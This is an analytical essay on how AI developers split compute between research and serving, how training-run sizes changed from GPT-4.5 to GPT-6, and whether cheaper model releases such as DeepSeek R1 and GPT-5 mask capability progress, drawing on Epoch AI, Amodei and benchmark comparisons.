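In six months of 2026, Anthropic therefore spent more on R&D compute than in all of 2025. Serving took a much smaller share of revenue, which left more for research. Cheaper serving probably isn't the only reason, because higher prices also reduce that share. In June, Anthropic opened a new tier with Claude Fable 5, at twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!* The 2025 figures are based partly on projections from December of that year.

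Customers also got some of the benefit. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, the company estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its compute and infrastructure spending rose by about $4.3 billion over the same period. The comparison is rough because Anthropic made its largest price cuts late in the third quarter and was paying extra for short-term compute.

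Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the filing that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure per dollar of revenue in early 2025, but 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio fell even though compute spending had quadrupled in a year, because revenue had grown almost fifteenfold.

The final training run can be a small part of a company's R&D spending. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to serving users or to final runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's R&D compute that year at about $5 billion. It also estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million and that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost slightly less. GPT-4.5's final run would therefore have cost less than a tenth as much as OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

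More recent figures for OpenAI are less certain. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Claw Times, relaying The Wall Street Journal's reporting on confidential investor documents, puts the research part at roughly $30 billion, rising to $121 billion by 2028. If both are right, R&D takes about 60% of OpenAI's compute spending this year. This is roughly consistent with The Dwarkesh Podcast's argument that serving takes close to half or more, up from about a quarter in 2024. The podcast also says developers don't want serving to dominate, because they would in effect be admitting that better models are no longer worth the investment.

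Because prices change, spending on compute can grow faster or slower than the amount of compute it buys. Chips of a given performance get cheaper over time, but the Dwarkesh Podcast reports that spot prices for compute had risen by more than 40% from a low in February. The total supply also grows more slowly than these budgets. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5× a year since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI must therefore be taking a larger share of the supply, paying more for it, or both. They have room to take more, since Epoch AI says most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

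### GPT-5's smaller training run

Final training runs did shrink at least once. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the company very likely used less compute to train it than it used for GPT-4.5.

Each generation of GPT before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue the pattern, which puts GPT-4 at about 10²⁵. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4.

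GPT-4.5 scored at least as well on benchmarks as the trend in pretraining compute predicted, so it was not a failure of pretraining. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated that trend from eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. But GPT-4.5 was expensive to use. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists it at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI also thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

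By then, OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Epoch AI illustrates this with hypothetical round numbers, in which OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. Developers had usually kept to about that ratio until late 2024, when the techniques behind reasoning models made post-training much more effective. With those techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance. Tripling post-training was also at least as useful as tripling pretraining, but would cost an extra $4 million instead of $400 million.

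This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself and get an even better model. Epoch AI's answer is mainly that OpenAI lacked time. Post-training a large model takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive than on a small one, and needs high-quality data that OpenAI would have had to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since 2023.

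Epoch AI is less sure that serving costs mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one. Serving costs may have mattered more than Epoch AI suggests. Reasoning models write many more tokens per answer, which would have been very expensive at $150 per million tokens, and distillation would have added a step to a project already short of time.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept the money it saved on GPT-5's final training run, which was $180 million in Epoch AI's example. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final run took less, an exception to the general growth of training runs.

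The same was true of other leading models for a while. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs were growing about 5× a year, which would compound to 56-fold over that period. But some of the resulting models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than rivals that used less compute.

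### Did GPT-6 reverse the trend?

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6, would take far more compute to train than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. Gains from post-training were cheap only while it was a tiny part of the training budget. By one estimate, developers could increase spending on post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, the $2 million in the example would become $200 million in eight months, as much as GPT-4.5's pretraining, and $2 billion in a year. After that, tripling post-training would mean almost tripling the whole training budget. OpenAI was also about to get many more chips.

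Epoch AI said the forecast could be wrong if developers run short of good pretraining data or of practice environments for reinforcement learning. The result could also depend on whether a model's compute total includes the compute behind any larger model that wrote training data for it.

OpenAI's actions in 2026 fit the forecast, although the evidence is indirect. GPT-5.5, which reportedly had a newly trained base model, and GPT-6 Astra each cost at least twice as much as its predecessor, and Cotra and colleagues found that the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models had begun to fall much faster. A return to larger pretraining runs would explain both changes, but a higher markup could also explain the prices, and better methods or data could explain the loss. The evidence that GPT-6 used more compute than GPT-5 is fairly good, but the evidence that it used more than GPT-4.5 is much weaker.

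### The strongest model and the cheaper one

Another way to see what developers did with their gains is to compare what one company sells at the same time. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, twice the price of Claude Opus 5.5, which was seven weeks older. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores for both, and for Fable 5.1, which cost $10 and $50:

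| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index (paid freelance projects) | 41.3% | 21.3% | 17.9% |
| RoboDojo Sim (robotics) | 64.9% | 39.4% | 27.6% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) | 74.6% | 58.7% | 52.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2% | 67.7% | 65.6% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 32.4% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
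| AA-Briefcase (office work), Elo rating | 1785 | 1800 | 1669 |

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Fable 5.2 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 5.5. The two models were only 2 points apart on OSWorld. On AA-Briefcase, Opus had a slightly higher Elo rating, but Fable was 5 points ahead on a separate score.

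Fable 5.2's odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 2.6 times Opus's on the Remote Labor Index but only 1.2 times on OSWorld. Odds can differ widely even when scores are near 100%, so the limited room between high scores doesn't explain this contrast. The extra capability seems to be concentrated in long, open-ended work. This fits Anthropic's advice to use Fable for ambitious technical projects and Opus for most everyday coding and office work.

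Fable 5.2 costs less than twice as much as Opus 5.5 on long jobs, because cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens on both. The 68-step agent job from the earlier example costs $7.60 on Fable 5.2 and $4.80 on Opus 5.5. If freelance projects took that many tokens on either model, each success would cost about $18 with Fable and $23 with Opus. The more expensive model would then be the better deal, at least for a buyer who can tell which results are good. In practice, the two may use different numbers of tokens.

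Anthropic also improved its cheaper line. Three weeks after Fable 5.1 came out, Opus 5.5 beat it on every test in the table, at 40% of the price for input and output. In November, Anthropic charged 20% less for a much stronger Fable. Within ten weeks, the company had used its progress both to make an existing level of capability cheaper and to raise the highest level on sale.

Even the strongest models could still improve a lot. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Fable's advantage over Opus may come from more parameters, more post-training or better data, but the benchmarks can't show which, and Anthropic doesn't publish enough to tell.

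### What the budgets would have been otherwise

A developer can save money on training even as its budget rises. Suppose it spent $1 billion last year and needs nine times as much effective compute to beat its rivals this year. If its researchers find a threefold efficiency gain, it spends $3 billion instead of $9 billion and saves $6 billion. But if $3 billion is the most it can raise, it saves nothing, and the efficiency gain goes entirely into a stronger model. The budget is $3 billion in both cases, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the developer saved money.

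The second case is probably closer to reality. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry can't meet demand for compute even with record investment of nearly $700 billion expected this year. A company that can't get as much compute as it wants has little reason to leave any unused when training becomes more efficient. It might still move some compute from training to serving, but Anthropic's R&D spending rose too.

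It is harder to say that efficiency gains caused the larger budgets, because revenue alone could have caused them. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and that Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. SemiAnalysis expected Anthropic to put its profit margins into new models. But customers pay more for better models, and efficiency gains help make models better, so revenue and efficiency aren't independent explanations.

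Spending also comes before its results. Some of the compute Anthropic bought in the third quarter of 2026 went into models it hasn't released, and some went into experiments that will never produce a model. If public models improve slowly while budgets rise, the money may have been wasted, or the company may have something better that it isn't selling. Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem to be much better than the public Fable 5.2. It scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, less than a point higher than Fable.

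Serving and research are also getting harder to separate. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Running a finished model takes the same chips and software whether the user is a researcher or a customer, but the researcher is using it to build the next model. A company that counted its researchers' use as serving would understate how much it invests in stronger models.

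## Does a price cut hide capability progress?

When a developer releases a new version of a model at half the old price and with about the same scores, many observers conclude that AI progress is slowing. There is an argument that they shouldn't. It has three premises:

1. The price of a fixed level of capability falls several-fold a year as a matter of course.
2. A developer can use an efficiency gain to charge less, to build a stronger model, or to do some of each.
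3. A single release shows only what the developer chose to do that time.

If all three are true, the price of a new version is a poor gauge of how fast capability is advancing.

The fall in prices is well documented for buyers who always look for the best deal, though average list prices have fallen more slowly. Looking at a single release can be misleading, as OpenAI's releases of September 2026 show. GPT-6 Sol was about as capable as its predecessor at half the price, but less than three weeks earlier OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a stronger and more expensive model.

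Dario Amodei made a stronger version of this argument in January 2025, when he objected to treating AI as "a single thing of constant quality" that starts out expensive and gets cheaper. He said that developers often find improvements worth about 1.2× in training compute, sometimes 2×, and occasionally 10×, and that they put the entire gain into smarter models because a smarter model is worth much more to them than the money saved.

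"Entire" is too strong, because Amodei's own example of falling prices is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much to use. Customers got both a better model and a price cut equivalent to 6.3× a year. But the argument depends only on the premise that developers have a choice, not on Amodei's stronger claim.

### Two developers with the same gain

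Suppose developers A and B each sell a model that scores 40% on Amodei's hypothetical coding test, where a tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points. Each model cost $10 million to train and sells for $10 per million tokens. Both developers then find the same fourfold gain in pretraining efficiency, which reduces the parameters and data needed by the same factor.

A trains an equally good model with a quarter of the compute. By the square-root rule, the new model costs half as much to run, and A halves its price. B spends $10 million again. Its new model is the same size as the old one and costs the same to run, but it was trained with four times the effective compute and scores 52%.

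Developers C and D start from the same position and also halve their prices, but neither has found an efficiency gain. C accepts a lower markup on its existing model. D trains a model less than half the size on more data, which takes 29% more training compute, as in the earlier example from Sardana and colleagues.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain | 4× | 4× | None | None |
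| Price per million tokens | $10 → $5 | $10 | $10 → $5 | $10 → $5 |
| Best score at any price | 40% | 40% → 52% | 40% | 40% |
| Cost of training the new model | $2.5 million | $10 million | No new model | $12.9 million |
| New weights (trained parameters) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Someone who watches only prices would think that A, C and D had made equal progress and B none, while someone who watches only the best score would see B's progress but miss A's.

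The score at a fixed price is a better measure of progress. With the old methods, a model half the size, trained with a quarter of the compute, would have scored 28% and sold for $5. A therefore raises the score available for $5 from 28% to 40%, and B raises the score available for $10 from 40% to 52%. Both add 12 points, which correctly suggests that they made the same discovery.

But C and D also raise the score available for $5 to 40%. C is easy to rule out if we know whether the weights changed. To tell A from D, we need to know the training compute, which fell to a quarter in one case and rose by 29% in the other. OpenAI and Anthropic rarely publish that number, so outsiders often can't tell which happened.

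### DeepSeek and the $6 million model

DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost close to $600 billion in value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, attributed the fall to DeepSeek, which said it had developed its new model for under $6 million. That was 3% to 5% of what OpenAI had reportedly spent on its reasoning model, o1.

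The $6 million was in fact the cost of training V3, and DeepSeek had published it a month before the shares fell. R1's additional cost became public only later in 2025. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) give these figures, assuming that an Nvidia H800 chip rents for $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3 | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
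| Teaching V3 to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training V3 | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Turning V3 into R1 | 147,000 | $0.29 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.87 million |

These figures are believable within their limited scope. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's published size and training data and got about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The check assumes that the published amount of training data is correct, which Amodei notes outsiders can't verify.

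However, the table covers only the final runs. DeepSeek says its figure for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments, and the figure for R1 excludes tests on a smaller model. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) compares the $6 million to the price of one part in a product. It estimates that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and had about 50,000 chips of the same generation as those used for V3. V3 trained on 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number.

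Amodei also argued that the $6 million was unsurprising. If costs fall about 4× a year, a guess that may count some hardware gains twice, then by the end of 2024 a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost 3 to 4 times less to train than the originals. Amodei judged V3 worse than those models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so matching it should take half as much compute. Together, these two factors mean that a model like V3 could cost about 8 times less and still be on trend.

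Amodei said only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If it cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, a smaller saving than the trend predicts. But this depends on the factor of two, which is Amodei's judgement of a competitor's model. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat Sonnet on a set of mathematics problems, 90.2% to 78.3%, and lost on fixing software bugs, 42.0% to 50.8%. If the two models were equally good overall, the trend would predict a saving of at most 4×, and V3 would be somewhat ahead of it. With a trend of 3× a year, V3 would be ahead by a factor of 1.8, which is less than a year's progress. The comparison with o1 in the press implied a saving of 20 to 33 times.

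Amodei's case is weaker where he compares training cost with price. He points out that an 8-fold fall in training cost is less steep than the 10-fold fall in price from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This doesn't show that V3 was ordinary, because by the square-root rule, a 10-fold fall in price would require a 100-fold gain in pretraining efficiency if nothing else contributed.

R1's price is harder to explain than V3's training cost. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers the AI industry, puts it at about 1/27 of o1's. An 8-fold saving in training would make a model only about 2.8 times cheaper to run, which leaves almost a factor of 10 unexplained. Lovely argues that if DeepSeek was on trend, American companies must have had healthy profit margins until DeepSeek undercut them. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* casts doubt on margins as an explanation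 for a gap this large, and suggests that DeepSeek may have run models more efficiently than its competitors because it could tune its software to its own data centres. Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain customers, though they also credit a design that shrinks the model's cache by about 93%.

All three explanations may be partly right. In any case, people were not reacting to price alone. A month before R1, Google released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which caused no comparable alarm. It was about 7 times cheaper than R1, according to an investor whom Second Thoughts cites, and Patel and colleagues report that it beat R1 on the three benchmarks Google published.

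### What the cost headlines missed

The most important news about R1 was arguably its capability. DeepSeek spent about 5% more than it had on V3, and the model's AIME score rose from 39.2% to 79.8%. In competitive programming, it went from beating 59% of human participants to beating 96%. According to Amodei, reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. The results were evidence that capability could rise quickly for a while, but the headlines focused on the low cost.

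The same thing happened when DeepSeek published R1's additional cost of $294,000. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* treated that figure as refuting Amodei's forecast that training a new model could one day cost $100 billion. But the forecast was about building models better than any that existed, and the $294,000 paid for only the last stage of matching an existing one. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* was more careful, adding the $6 million for V3 and noting that the total was still well below the tens of millions that rival models had probably cost.

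Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. He runs a competitor, and he wrote the essay to defend American limits on chip exports to China, which would hold DeepSeek back. He also asked for a ban on another type of chip that Nvidia could still sell to China, in an interview with ChinaTalk. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what he says about Sonnet's cost.

Some researchers at leading American AI companies told Lovely that DeepSeek's results were about what they expected, but they too work for DeepSeek's competitors. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* is a more independent source, and it also treats V3 as an example of a long-running trend. It notes that V3 matched or beat Meta's largest Llama 3 model with about a tenth of the training compute. That is a large reduction for models released five months apart, though a gap between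 two companies' models is weak evidence of the yearly rate of progress.

Other critics mostly address parts of the essay other than the cost curve. A commenter in a forum discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, found it strange that Amodei never mentions R1-Zero, which the commenter considered DeepSeek's most important result. R1-Zero is a version of R1 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without worked examples to copy. If the commenter is right, Amodei was wrong to call R1 much less interesting than V3, and his focus on costs also led him to overlook a new method. In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer disputes that export controls can decide who wins, which could be right even if Amodei's account of costs is correct.

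### GPT-5 and the opposite mistake

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people decided that AI progress had stalled. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, written within days, describes mostly disappointed reactions on social media, with some people pushing back their forecasts for advanced AI and a few talking about the end of pretraining as a way to improve models.

In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people overestimated DeepSeek's R1 because they thought it had cost very little, then made the reverse mistake with GPT-5. They underestimated it because they assumed it had cost a great deal and expected a matching leap in ability, though OpenAI had very likely used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that the company could have built another giant model but lacked the chips to serve it to everyone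 who wanted it, so it tried to "optimize for inference cost" instead.

The name also encouraged people to wrongly compare the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and users were already used to those gains. GPT-5 was a very large improvement on GPT-4 but a modest one on o3.

GPT-5 was several models under one name. Willison (2025) quotes the academic Ethan Mollick as pointing out that GPT-5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index at its high reasoning setting, but at its minimal setting it ranked below the older GPT-4.1. Software chose between the models automatically, so two people who asked "GPT-5" the same question could form very different views of the state of AI.

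Comparing a model's results with an earlier forecast gives better evidence of progress than anyone's impression. Wildeford, in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, had predicted from past trends that GPT-5 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 54 minutes. METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes, within Wildeford's 90% interval of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. By this measure, progress was roughly on trend, in a release that also made ChatGPT faster and cheaper.

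Wildeford is less optimistic than Mowshowitz. He argues that GPT-5 is strong evidence against the hope, or fear, that more reinforcement learning would produce extremely fast progress in 2025. He also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had chosen a smaller model for its speed or because a larger one hadn't helped enough. Altman's explanation supports the first reason, but Altman had an obvious interest in giving it.

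GPT-5 is therefore an imperfect example of a low price hiding progress. Much of the disappointment had other causes, such as usage limits, faulty switching between models, and the loss of GPT-4o's flattering personality. Mowshowitz also had a stake in the debate, because he wanted Washington to keep preparing for advanced AI and to maintain export controls, and he feared that officials would use GPT-5 to justify doing neither. But he admits that these officials had for months favoured selling chips abroad, so the misreading probably gave them a talking point more than it shaped their views.

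### Cheaper is also better

A lower price for the same or better work is itself progress, and in the example above, A's discovery was worth exactly as much as B's. But it is a mistake to use the price as evidence of how good the best models are or will soon be. It is also a mistake to count every price cut as technical progress, since C cut its price without discovering anything.

Price and capability are harder to separate for a buyer with a fixed budget, who can spend the savings from a price cut on longer reasoning. Toby Ord estimated that a reasoning model needs about 100 times as much reasoning to raise its AIME score from 20% to 80%. If each doubling of reasoning adds about the same number of points, a fall in token prices to a quarter of their previous level could gain the buyer about 18 points from the same model for the same money.

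Price also determines who can use a capability. Wildeford estimates that about 98% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing in August 2025. Those users were limited to the models OpenAI could afford to give away. GPT-5 was better than the free model they had before, even if experts with expensive subscriptions noticed little difference. Epoch AI reports in its review of 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were at most a year behind the frontier.

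The price of a fixed capability is the right measure for many purposes. It matters more than the best model's score to a school that wants tutoring software, and to a government that wants to know how soon criminals will be able to afford a dangerous ability. But a government needs to watch the best models, whatever they cost, if it is preparing for abilities that no model has yet.

The best score can mislead too, because a developer can raise it by spending more on every answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among the best-value models, about half of the progress on one science exam was associated with higher running costs. Mowshowitz cites the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who says that models improve steadily at any given speed and cost, but that progress looks faster to someone who follows the more expensive ones. Anyone who points to an impressive expensive model to dismiss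 a disappointing cheap one should also ask how much more the expensive one costs to run.

A score that was expensive to achieve still shows that the task is possible. But a fair estimate of the rate of progress requires comparing models at the same cost and reporting the best score at any cost separately.

### Could cheap releases mean a real slowdown?

The most serious objection is that developers may release cheaper models because they can't build much better ones. Developer A might have halved its price only after trying B's plan and scoring 41%, and its public release would look the same either way.

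In its essay on compute spending, Epoch AI defends a view close to Amodei's, but concedes that if AI is approaching a limit, efficiency gains will mostly turn into savings, because there will be nothing better to spend them on. Something similar happened with computers. The cost of computing fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006, but for the first few decades spending on computers rose, from a negligible share of the US economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. After the dot-com crash, the share declined, even though computers kept getting cheaper. One possible reason is that most people who wanted a computer already had one.

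Epoch AI expects AI to be different because it could replace human labour. Labour earns about 60% of US national income, roughly 100 times what the country spends on computing hardware. If AI can do more and more of that work, companies should spend more on AI as it gets cheaper. This is plausible, but it depends on models continuing to improve, so we can't use it to show that a particular run of cheap releases isn't a slowdown.

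Anyone who believes that price cuts hide capability progress should say in advance what would change their mind. Otherwise they could explain every disappointing release as a decision to save money, and nothing would count as evidence of a slowdown. A good test is whether the best score at any price stops rising over several releases from several developers, even though training compute keeps growing. One developer's cheap model can't meet that standard, and neither can a model like GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than its predecessor.

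How a developer made its model cheaper also matters. A price cut that came entirely from distillation or a lower markup would not be a sign of better models to come. But Epoch AI expected V3's main innovations to improve the largest models too, and therefore to lead to larger training runs.

In August 2025, the evidence was compatible with a slowdown, though GPT-5 was on METR's trend, which was evidence against a sharp one. The best models have kept improving since then. In autumn 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting prices, the success rate of Anthropic's best public model on paid freelance projects more than doubled in about ten weeks.
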